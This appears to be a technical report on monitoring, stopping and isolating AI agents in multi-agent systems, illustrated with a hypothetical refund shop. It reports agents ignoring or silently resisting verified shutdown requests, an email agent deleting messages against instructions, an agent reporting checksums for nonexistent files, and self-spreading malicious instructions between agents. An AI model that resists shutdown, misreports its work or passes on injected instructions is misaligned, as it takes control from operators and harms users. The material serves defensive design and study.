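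*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study kept 48 programs, written with five different coding tools in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error, regardless of the tool or language.

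Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily masks a lone bad program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members shared a fault. Voting among monitors should likewise mask one broken copy well but do little to correct a fault that they share.

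Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies, so upgrading both monitors may make their errors more alike.

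These figures show which wrong answer models choose, not how often they are wrong on the same question. A monitor that can only approve or hold a refund has just one way to be wrong about each refund, so the second measure matters more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides it for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

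effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. If two refund monitors' misses were as strongly correlated as the judges' errors, both monitors would miss 10.3% of harmful refunds, close to the 11% in the example above.

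Kohli's questions were often ambiguous even to people, and fraud may produce a different correlation, so the shop should measure its own. In the same study, the best single model matched or beat the nine-model vote on every dataset. A designer with labeled test cases should therefore first look for a better single monitor, which would also be cheaper than a panel.

### When monitors see one another's verdicts

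Monitors can also become less independent when they communicate with each other. Reid and colleagues call the result false consensus, and trace part of it to training that makes models agreeable to users. In a group, each model may shift toward the apparent majority view, making that majority look stronger to the next model.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured this by asking each model a question alone and then again after telling it that several others unanimously preferred a different answer. The method can also show when discussion helps, since a model that starts out wrong may accept a correction. But *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that a wrong consensus was more likely to mislead a model that had been right than a right consensus was to correct one that had been wrong. Attributing an answer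 to an authority also made models more likely to choose it, whether or not it was correct.

One proposed remedy is to add a dissenting agent, or devil's advocate, but *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) suggests that one may not be enough. When other agents pushed a wrong answer, large models adopted it 7.1% of the time with no ally and 6.0% with one. The smallest models adopted it 28% of the time with no ally and 29% with one, and their rate changed substantially only as their allies approached a majority. Large models conformed much less throughout, which is a reason not to save money by using several small models in a discussion.

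In the AI Village, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google searched for an invented list of 93 contacts, which shows how persistent a false consensus can become. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the other agents tended to accept what o3 told them and write it into their own memories as fact. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents and the help desk. According to AI Digest's timeline, o3 reported checksums, codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that didn't exist. AI Digest writes that the agents gave up and recognized that the list had never existed, while Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in to end the search.

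A simple program could have reported that the file was empty and that one of the searching agents had created it. Reid and colleagues recommend labeling each shared file with who made it and the evidence it was based on. They think mixing models helps, but only to a limited extent, since this group was already mixed. Similarly, in the refund shop, if worker 7 writes "manager approved" in an order note, three monitors that read the note may all count it as evidence. The gateway should show them where the note came from, or check the approval against the manager's own account.

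### How well the remedies work

Using **different models** protects against an outage or a faulty update at one provider, but it helps less with errors of judgment. In Kohli's study, the average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. If two monitors each miss 20% of cases, switching from the same family to different ones would reduce the share that both miss only from about 11% to 10.2%. The pair with the most strongly correlated errors was an Anthropic model and a Google model. The designer should choose the pair of models that misses the fewest test cases together, regardless of which companies made them.

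Blind voting means that each monitor gives its verdict before seeing any others. It should be the default because it adds almost no overhead and prevents monitors from following one another. It doesn't remove errors they share, though. Kohli's nine judges answered separately but provided only as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Blind voting also prevents monitors from correcting one another through discussion. When blind verdicts differ, the gateway can request evidence, such as the scan record, instead of having the monitors try to persuade one another.

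**Non-AI checks** are the most promising source of independence because they can use different evidence as well as a different method. A persuasive message may fool every language model that reads it, but it doesn't create a parcel scan. If the language model and the scan check each missed 20% of harmful refunds for unrelated reasons, together they would miss 4%. A thief can still defeat both by returning an empty box and sending a convincing message.

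Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make backups fail differently. The shop can do the same by listing everything its monitors share, including the policy file, the gateway's records, the cloud account and the staff who can change them. If both monitors read the policy file that the workers use, one corrupted line will cause errors in all of them. The second monitor should check against an approved copy that no agent can edit.

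### When everyone leaves the check to someone else

Adding agents can also reduce how much each one checks. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. For example, people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

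In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news without spreading misinformation. A model's performance on its own therefore didn't predict how a team of its copies would behave.

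Team members mostly kept to their assigned parts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker on the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to fix any part of the system, worked better. Averaged over the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 points higher with a safety lead than with the ordinary team. A safety document written by the manager added 15 points, and the two together added 32. The lead alone had uneven results on two of the five models. The combination was the most reliable, although it still left Opus 4.6 about 8 points behind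 the single agent on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, in teams that were building software, not monitoring payments. Still, a similar gap could arise between monitors. If one checks the amount, another the parcel scan and a third the customer's message, each may approve its part of a refund that looks suspicious only as a whole. The shop should make one monitor responsible for the whole refund and give it a written definition of harm. Unlike the safety lead in the experiment, this monitor needs only the authority to hold refunds. The other monitors should vote before they see its decision, because models readily follow an authority.

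### Choosing a voting rule

The best rule depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost. The table assumes that each monitor catches 80% of the 10 harmful refunds a day and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The last two columns also assume that half of the misses and half of the false alarms have a common cause.

| Hold the refund if | Caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Caught, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
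|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor flags it | 8 | 1,000 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Either of two flags it | 9.6 | 2,000 | 8.9 | 1,500 |
| Both of two flag it | 6.4 | 10 | 7.1 | 500 |
| Two of three flag it | 9.0 | 30 | 8.7 | 500 |

Each extra monitor that checks every refund costs $1,000 a day at one cent a check. If the monitors share half of their errors, the either-of-two rule catches 0.9 more harmful refunds a day, worth $36. It also adds 500 false alarms a day at $1 each, so it isn't worth using for $40 refunds. Two-of-three voting saves about $530 a day but requires $2,000 a day in extra checks.

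Using the second monitor only on refunds that the first has flagged is much cheaper, at about $10 a day, and gives the same result as requiring both monitors to flag a refund. The 500 remaining false alarms would still cost more than the $284 of fraud prevented. If the second check's errors were unrelated to the first's, only 10 false alarms would remain and the noisy monitor would be worth using. A check of warehouse records might come close to that independence. For routine refunds, the main benefit of an independent check is fewer false alarms.

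The either-of-two rule makes more sense for rare, irreversible actions. Suppose agents request 20 permanent deletions of customer records a day, and a wrong one costs $100,000. A second monitor adds 20 cents a day in checks and about one false alarm every 10 days, which is worth it to reduce the miss rate from 20% to 11%.

The voting rule also affects delay. If each monitor is slow on one refund in 100, waiting for all three holds up about 3,000 refunds a day. A two-of-three vote can finish as soon as two monitors agree. If the monitors slow down independently and the two quickest agree, slow responses would hold up only about 30 refunds a day. But monitors that share a provider may all slow down at once.

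An intruder who takes over one of two monitors can hold every refund if either monitor can impose a hold alone, or get every refund approved if both must agree to a hold. Two-of-three voting withstands one compromised monitor, but only if the login that controls it doesn't also give access to either of the others.

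## Stopping agents and everything they have started

When an alarm or a person triggers a stop, the operator usually has to end more than one program. An agent that handles refunds may have a payment in progress, a sub-agent searching the warehouse records, a retry waiting in a queue, and an access key that would still work from another machine. Kelly, on the software vendor Waxell's blog, describes stopping an agent as several separate operations in different systems, all of which have to succeed. For example, ending the agent's program doesn't cancel its access keys.

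### The stop procedure

If all the refund workers have gone wrong, the shop could stop them in this order:

1. Block new runs. The platform stops starting agents and suspends scheduled jobs and automatic retries, so that the orchestrator can't replace workers as they stop.
2. Freeze tool access. The gateway refuses every payment request from the workers.
3. Revoke credentials. The payment service cancels the workers' keys, in case one of them has a key that works without the gateway.
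4. Signal every descendant. The platform tells each agent below the orchestrator in the delegation graph to stop.
5. End the processes. The platform waits about 10 seconds, copies the memory and temporary files of any agent still running, and shuts its program down.
6. Settle or reverse half-finished transactions.
7. Confirm that nothing is still acting.
8. Preserve the evidence.

The shop stops losing money at step 2 if every payment passes through the gateway, and at step 3 if a worker has found a way around it. The later steps keep the fault from starting again and correct the records, and they can take an hour without adding much to the loss.

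*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, has a similar procedure for withdrawing delegated work. It also requires the operator to declare in advance how long a revocation may take, and to call in people if it takes longer. The shop might set that limit at two minutes. If some workers were still active after that, staff would use a blunter stop, such as revoking every key to the payment service.

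**Half-finished transactions.** Suppose a worker marks each order as refunded three seconds after sending the refund. At 100 refunds a minute, an abrupt stop would leave about five orders unmarked even though the refunds had been sent. An ordinary program can repair these orders if every refund carries a unique reference. It looks up each reference at the payment service, marks the order if the money has gone, and returns the claim to the queue if it hasn't. If the payment service has no clear record, the order stays on hold. The payment service should also reject a second refund with the same reference, which prevents a double payment even if the repair program makes a mistake. Without the repair program, the workers would have to keep their permission to update orders for a few seconds after losing their permission to send refunds.

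Reversing completed refunds takes more care. If the fault lasted 10 minutes and a tenth of the 1,000 refunds were harmful, reversing all 1,000 would take money back from 900 honest customers. Staff should therefore cancel refunds still in the 30-minute hold, return the legitimate ones to the queue, and review completed ones individually.

**Checking that the stop worked.** An agent's report that it has stopped is weak evidence, so the shop should check the payment service's log, the model provider's usage records and the list of running programs, and keep watching until the longest lease and longest retry delay have passed. It can also try a revoked key on a test refund, which the payment service should refuse. The AOS procedure calls for a list of any agents that the stop couldn't reach.

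Investigators will need the agents' instructions and memories, the model version, the shared policy file and the gateway's logs. The AOS records also include how long the revocation took to spread and which actions agents completed before it reached them. Staff should suspend any job that automatically deletes old files.

The law offers little guidance on these steps. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. For the refund shop, a sensible restart would begin with one worker. If the cause is still there, one worker can lose $2,000 in 10 minutes, while all 20 can lose $40,000.

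### Orphaned agents

An orchestrator and its sub-agents often run as separate programs on different machines, each with its own credentials and connection to the model. Shutting down the orchestrator may therefore leave the others running. A worker with 30 claims in its queue would still process them, which takes six minutes and could cost $1,200. Shutting down the orchestrator can also make the workers harder to stop, because it may have been the only program that could cancel their tasks or that had a list of the workers it had started.

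Recursive shutdown passes a stop signal down the delegation graph, from each agent to the ones it started. In the earlier example, an orchestrator has 155 agents below it on three levels. If each link passes the signal on 99% of the time, and a failure cuts off everything beneath it, about four of the 155 never receive it. If the platform signals every agent directly, with the same 1% failure rate, it misses one or two. Direct signals also don't depend on a faulty agent to pass them on. With either method, the platform needs a complete record of the delegation graph and must block new runs before it sends the signal, or agents may start others that the signal misses.

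Leases don't require a message to reach the agent. With a 60-second lease on its payment key, an orphaned worker can send about five more refunds after renewals stop, or $200. All 20 workers together could send $4,000. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking authority across organizations, suggests a formula for how many actions remain possible after a revocation:

remaining actions ≈ v × (TTL + δ)

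Here v is the rate at which the agent acts, TTL is the length of the lease, and δ is the time the revocation takes to spread. If the stop reaches the service that renews leases 15 seconds late, the worker can send about $250 instead of $200. The limit holds only if the payment service checks the lease when it sends the money. If it checks when the worker submits the refund, payments already in the queue will still go out.

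Lease times can add up along a chain of delegation. If each agent renews the leases of the agents it started, and the operator stops renewing the top agent's lease, that agent can still renew its sub-agent's lease just before its own runs out, and so on down the chain. With 60-second leases, an agent at the third level could keep acting for almost three minutes and send about $600. The AOS design prevents this by forbidding a delegated permission from outliving the one it came from, unless the delegated permission has independent authority. All three levels then stop within 60 seconds.

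Other designs make an agent's credentials depend on its parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which require a parent agent to prove at intervals that it is still running. If the proofs stop, its descendants' credentials lapse after a limited time. This works when the parent crashes or the operator shuts it down, but a faulty parent can keep sending proofs, so the operator must still be able to cut it off. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a sub-agent's credential is valid only as part of a chain that leads back through its parent, so revoking the parent's credential invalidates every credential below it.

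An agent may also have more than one parent. Worker 7 might take tasks from both the refund orchestrator and an orchestrator that handles exchanges. VERA defines the agents that lose authority when an operator withdraws a set of delegation links R from a graph G as

reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

These are the agents that a chain of delegation reached before the change but no longer reaches. If the shop withdraws only the refund orchestrator's links, worker 7 stays active because the exchange orchestrator still authorizes it. This is the right result when the shop is retiring one orchestrator. But if worker 7 is itself the danger, the shop should withdraw every link that leads to it.

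Short leases make workers depend on the renewal service. If workers renew a 60-second lease every 20 seconds, a three-minute outage of that service stops all of them for two minutes or slightly longer, delaying between 200 and 233 refunds. Workers with five-minute leases would keep working through the outage, but an orphan could send $1,000 before its lease expired. For refunds, the shorter lease is worth the occasional delay. Recursive shutdown and leases also complement each other, since recursive shutdown stops most agents in seconds and leases stop the ones it misses. If the four agents that missed the signal in the example were refund workers, they could send at most $800 in total before their 60-second leases expired.

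### Pause, graceful stop or hard kill

| | Pause | Graceful stop | Hard kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The harness holds the worker before its next step | The worker finishes or cancels its current refund, then exits | The platform ends the worker's program at once |
| What it depends on | The harness | The harness and the worker | The platform |
| What it leaves behind | The worker's memory, queue and unexpired credentials | Complete records, if the worker cooperates | Possibly a half-finished refund |
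| When to use it | The alarm may be false | The worker can do no serious harm in the next few seconds | The worker hasn't responded, or its next action could be dangerous |

A graceful stop is usually the best choice once the gateway has frozen payments. Giving all 20 workers 10 seconds to finish could cost $667 if they can still make payments, but almost nothing after the freeze. In some systems, a hard kill is dangerous. Perez gives the example of process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release of material that operators are trying to prevent, so trained staff shut the equipment down in a set order. An agent moving a phone network's software between machines probably also needs to be stopped in a set order.

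Pausing is the easiest stop to undo, but circumstances can change while the agent waits. Someone may have paid a customer by hand during the pause, so the agent should check each order again before it continues. Staff should find out what went wrong before they restore an agent's memory.

How quickly any of these stops takes effect depends partly on how the order reaches the agents. If the 20 workers check for a stop order every 30 seconds, they can pay another $2,000 in total before they see it. TechTarget recommends sending the order to agents immediately instead of waiting for them to check for it. It also recommends having agents lock themselves or limit what they do if they lose contact with the control system.

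Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, builds a simpler version in which the harness checks an outside stop flag before every step and the agent has no permission to change the flag. A refund worker could issue at most one more refund after the flag is set. Hemingway's first sample program keeps running if the flag is missing, although the article elsewhere recommends failing closed. A shop that copied the sample would lose its kill switch if somebody accidentally deleted the flag.

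### Human and automatic triggers

If all 20 workers pay every claim and staff take 30 minutes to decide to stop them, the shop can lose $120,000. An automatic stop after one minute limits the loss to $4,000. These figures assume no spending cap applies.

People may also fail to act when the danger is obvious. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally pressed it, but the man died 10 days later. With software, the problem may not be visible at all. Hemingway repeats an account of a research system in which two agents sent each other messages in a loop for 11 days. Every health check passed, and the owner discovered the loop from a bill for $47,000.

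An automatic trigger will sometimes stop healthy workers. If staff take 30 minutes to find that an alarm was false, the stop delays 3,000 refunds and costs the shop about $3,000. An automatic stop saves $116,000 when the fault is real, so the shop still comes out ahead with up to about 38 false stops for each real one. A false stop costs far more when the agents keep a phone network running, so those agents need more accurate triggers or a narrower automatic response, such as pausing only new repairs.

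A person and an automatic trigger can share the decision to stop an agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's procedure after the Hugging Face incident. When a monitor reports that an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it ultimately wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." For the refund shop, pausing payments first and investigating afterwards would be better than the 30-minute rule.

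### When the stop request goes to the agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had tried it on a test inbox for weeks. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. Her real inbox was much larger, which triggered compaction, a process that shortens an agent's earlier context to fit the model's limit. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It then began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails.

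Yue sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going. It stopped only after she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended all the processes there, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) and Yue's messages in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The account comes from Yue and her screenshots. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply doesn't establish why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible confession to something it has no record of.

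Both of Yue's safeguards were text for the model to read. The approval rule disappeared when the software shortened the context, and the stop commands reached an agent that was working on its task. A control outside the agent would have had neither weakness. For example, the mail service could have required her approval for each batch of deletions, or her phone could have let her revoke the agent's access to the mailbox.

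Tests suggest that models usually accept shutdown, but not always. The most recent large test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on software tasks. It ran 63,000 trials with seven models, using six wordings and placing each request at various points in the work. The models could call a tool to check whether an authorized operator had signed the request. On average, they failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming problems, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

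The table shows the results for the command-line tasks. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a stop request in a file or database result that the agent read while working, and the correct response was to continue.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
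| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, a model that readily obeys stop requests may also obey fake ones. Fable 5, by contrast, rejected nearly all the planted requests but also failed to stop for 23% of the genuine ones. In the refund shop, a fake stop request in a customer's message could halt a worker just as a technical fault could. Perez cites a worse case, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

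The signature check removed most failures. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the remaining failures came after the tool had confirmed the request was genuine. Some agents said they had not stopped because their work was unfinished. When no check was available, 77% of failures were silent, meaning the agent neither stopped nor said it would not. An operator should therefore check what the agent does next rather than wait for a refusal.

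Even a low failure rate matters when there are many agents. If each of 20 workers had a 1.4% chance of ignoring a stop request, independently of the others, the chance that at least one carried on would be about 25%. Copies of one model probably won't fail independently, so they might all stop on most occasions, but on others several might carry on together.

These rates apply to software work, and they record only the model's response, not whether a process ended. The tests also did not cover attempts to prevent an operator from requesting a shutdown. Models may behave differently if they recognize a test, although other models asked to judge the transcripts rated the developers' sessions about as realistic as real use.

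Earlier results looked more alarming. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to. Critics attribute much of this to unclear instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that adding one instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though only to 72% for Grok 4. It also cites a Google DeepMind team that eliminated the behavior in three models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown proceed. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the resistance, but probably not why agents in Biyani and colleagues' tests carried on after verifying a request. The cause makes little difference to an operator during an incident, because a worker agent that misunderstands a shutdown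 request pays out money just as fast as one that defies it.

Biyani and colleagues tested only how a model responds to its own shutdown, not whether it accepts the shutdown of *other* agents. They list a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, as related work. A designer can avoid relying on agents to accept each other's shutdown by having the platform, rather than another agent, carry out each stop.

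### What commercial kill switches do

Several companies now sell kill switches for agents, and most of what follows is their own description. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, says its AI Kill Switch terminates malicious agents in real time and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organization. However, EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported on November 3, the day of the launch, that the only part available was one that cuts an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the computers where agents run but had not given a date. The summary of CrowdStrike's launch announcement is also more modest, describing quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. A buyer should ask to see the product terminate an agent before relying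 on that function.

Cutting off the model stops an agent from planning new steps, but it may not stop work already under way. If a shop's agent has started a script that sends 500 refunds, the script can pay out $20,000 without calling the model again. To stop the refunds, the shop would also have to revoke the payment key.

MuleSoft, which belongs to Salesforce, says its Agent Kill Switch can stop a single request, a session, one agent or everything belonging to a customer organization. MuleSoft says no model gateway will pass on a stopped agent's traffic, neighboring agents will refuse its requests, and one command will restore the agent to its exact previous state.

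According to MuleSoft's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the block works only at gateways where an administrator has applied the kill-switch policy, and the feature supports only gateways that customers manage themselves. It identifies agents by an exact match of their registered names, so a gateway that reads the identity from a different field could let the agent through. A person must review the alarm before an agent is quarantined. By default, the monitor also waits an hour before repeating an alarm about the same agent and problem, so a faulty refund worker could pay out $12,000 before the second alarm if nobody noticed the first.

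Other products cover different parts of the stop procedure, and a "kill switch" may perform only one or two of the steps, so an operator comparing products should check which steps each one performs. Okta, which manages logins and permissions, says an administrator has to disable three records by hand to prevent an agent from obtaining new access tokens. An operator should also check how long existing tokens remain valid. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a single switch that rejects all tool calls through MintMCP's gateway, from people as well as agents, with no grace period. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes an automatic switch for one fault, a badly configured trigger that repeatedly starts agents on the same record.

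### Can a kill switch contain an incident?

Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, declares that the kill switch is dead but containment is not. There are good reasons to doubt that a switch is enough. Axios notes that strong AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull", and that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A stop may also come too late. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik calls CrowdStrike's kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). It may not undo messages already sent or data already read, and it may fail if an intruder has compromised the agent or the security system itself.

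The usual reply is that a kill switch should be one layer among several. Suppose the refund shop's kill switch fails to reach the workers once in every 20 uses, and staff then need 30 minutes to find another way to stop them. Each failure costs $120,000, an average of $6,000 per use. With 60-second leases as a backup, each failure costs at most $4,000, an average of at most $200 per use. This works only if the two controls fail for different reasons. If the kill switch and the lease renewals run on the same server, an intruder who takes over that server can block the stop and keep renewing the leases.

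Real-world incidents provide more evidence about missing stops than about failed ones. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving agents or physical harm usually lacked the technical means to carry it out. Incident databases probably exaggerate the problem, since a fault that somebody stops within a minute may never be reported. Even so, the figures are a reason to build more stop mechanisms.

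The skeptics are right about systems whose only safeguard is a switch, harm that is complete before anyone can react, and agents that have copied themselves to machines the operator doesn't control. If a worker can delete every customer record in two seconds, even the one-minute automatic stop is too slow, and the shop has to take away the permission to delete. But when a fault continues over minutes or hours, as in the refund shop, a working switch prevents most of the loss.

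## Cutting the links between agents

An operator who can't find the cause of a fault, or who needs to keep the system running, can leave the agents on and cut the links through which they affect one another. If an order note contains a bad instruction, for example, isolation keeps it from reaching agents that haven't yet seen it. Stopping the refund agents would leave the instruction in the note.

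### When to isolate instead of stopping

Isolation is most useful when an instruction is spreading faster than staff can find the agents that have adopted it. It also helps when nobody knows where the problem started. Suppose three of the shop's 20 workers begin approving claims without a parcel scan. If the shop splits the workers into four groups of five and new cases keep appearing in only one group, staff can start by examining those five workers and that group's files.

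There may be no single faulty agent to stop. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Cutting the links between agents can also let them keep working where stopping them all would do harm. For example, agents that maintain a phone network could go on repairing faults in their own regions while staff investigate.

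Isolating an agent does little to prevent harm it can do alone. A faulty refund worker can pay bad claims at $200 a minute without contacting any other worker, so the shop should also freeze that worker's payments.

### Finding the links

The shop's orchestrator and 20 workers form 210 possible pairs. Blocking direct messages between every pair achieves little if the agents can all write to the same file.

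| Link | Example in the refund shop | How to find it | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | One worker asks another about a claim | The message service's log | Block the sender or receiver at the message service |
| Shared files and memory | The policy file, notes on orders | Lists of who can read and write each file | Remove write access, or give each agent its own copy |
| Common tools | Two workers run code on the same machine | A marker test | Give each worker a separate machine and network |
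| Outside services | A supplier's help desk, a public wiki | Records of outgoing connections | Allow only listed addresses |

People can also carry an instruction from one agent to another, for example by asking an assistant to read a report that a colleague's assistant wrote.

A marker test checks for undocumented links between agents by writing a random string from one agent's environment and trying to read it from another's. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 publicly documented setups for running and testing agents, and reports marker tests on some of them. In the default setup of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, each run has its own container, a walled-off environment on a shared machine. But the containers were on the same network, and all three markers passed from one container to another. Disconnecting the receiving container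 from the network blocked the transfer. Another system, Harbor, gives each run a separate network, and the direct connection between runs failed.

The researchers supplied the address of the other container, so they showed that a channel existed but did not show that agents would find it. They also advise testing across successive runs, because a file left by agents in one run can influence agents in a later run.

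### The spreading arithmetic

Call an agent infected if it has adopted a bad instruction and passes it on. If it talks to k other agents, and each adopts the instruction with probability p, the average number it infects is

R = k × p

An agent that talks to 6 others and passes the instruction on with probability 0.3 infects 1.8 of them on average. Those infect about 3.2 more, who infect 5.8, so the instruction spreads. With 3 contacts, R is 0.9, each generation is smaller than the last, and the instruction eventually dies out. When R is below 1, the average number of agents infected in total, including the first, is

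1 / (1 − R)

For R = 0.9, the average is 10 agents, so an instruction could still reach up to half of the shop's workers before dying out. With 2 contacts, R is 0.6 and the average falls to 2.5. An operator should therefore aim for an R well below 1.

How long an infected agent stays connected matters as much as how many links it has. In Wu and colleagues' version of the calculation, k is the rate at which an infected agent contacts others, multiplied by the time until it recovers or somebody isolates it. If a worker contacts six others in an hour, quarantining it after 30 minutes reduces R from 1.8 to 0.9, just as removing half of its links would.

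The calculation rests on several assumptions that a real system may not meet:

- **Every contact is new.** Usually, one of an agent's six contacts is the agent that infected it. That leaves five, so R is 1.5. With three contacts it is 0.6. Contacts that overlap reduce it further.
- **Each contact gets one chance to adopt the instruction.** If it gets three independent chances, the probability rises from 30% to 66%, and even an agent with three contacts infects about two of them.
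- **Agents have similar numbers of contacts.** An infected orchestrator that talks to 20 workers would infect six.
- **Agents respond independently.** If all the workers run on one model, an average of 0.3 could mean that they nearly all accept some instructions and nearly all reject the others.

R is also only an average. With 6 new contacts and p = 0.3, about one outbreak in five still dies out by chance, so a fault that died out once could spread widely the next time.

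### How far instructions have spread in experiments

*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-spreading malicious instruction on agents that ran the OpenClaw software with five different models. The instruction completed its full cycle in 84% of trials with the most compliant model and 40% with the most resistant. The paper assumed that each agent has five contacts per round of interaction, and estimated that an infected agent would infect 4.2 others per round with the most compliant model and 2.0 with the most resistant. To bring those figures below 1, an operator would have to limit each agent to one contact per round with the compliant model or two with the resistant one, which would leave most teams of agents of little use.

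Repeated contact also made the instruction more likely to spread. The most resistant model accepted it and passed it on in 22% of first attempts, and in 40% of trials when the infected agent could try up to three times.

The researchers also used the measured rates to calculate what would happen among 40,000 agents if operators cleaned half of the infected ones in every round. They projected that between 37% and 58% of the agents would still be infected in the long run, because clean agents would keep catching the instruction.

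Isolation worked much better than written warnings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), temporary sandboxes that prevented agents from changing their permanent startup instructions cut complete infections to zero in the AgentWorm tests. The most specific written warning reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%, which still gives an R of 1.85 with five contacts. None of the 82 public configurations that the AgentWorm researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

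A warning worked much better in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). A paragraph about self-spreading ideas in the agents' startup instructions made them almost immune, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the self-spreading instruction. The two studies used different models and methods of spreading. A warning takes little effort to add, but an operator can't assume it will work as well against an untested attack.

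Where agents stored the instruction also made a large difference to its spread in this study. Agents that wrote it into their startup file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that saved it elsewhere. With six contacts, R would be 3.3 for the first group and 1.0 for the second. Making the startup file read-only is therefore probably one of the most valuable restrictions, although Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test this directly.

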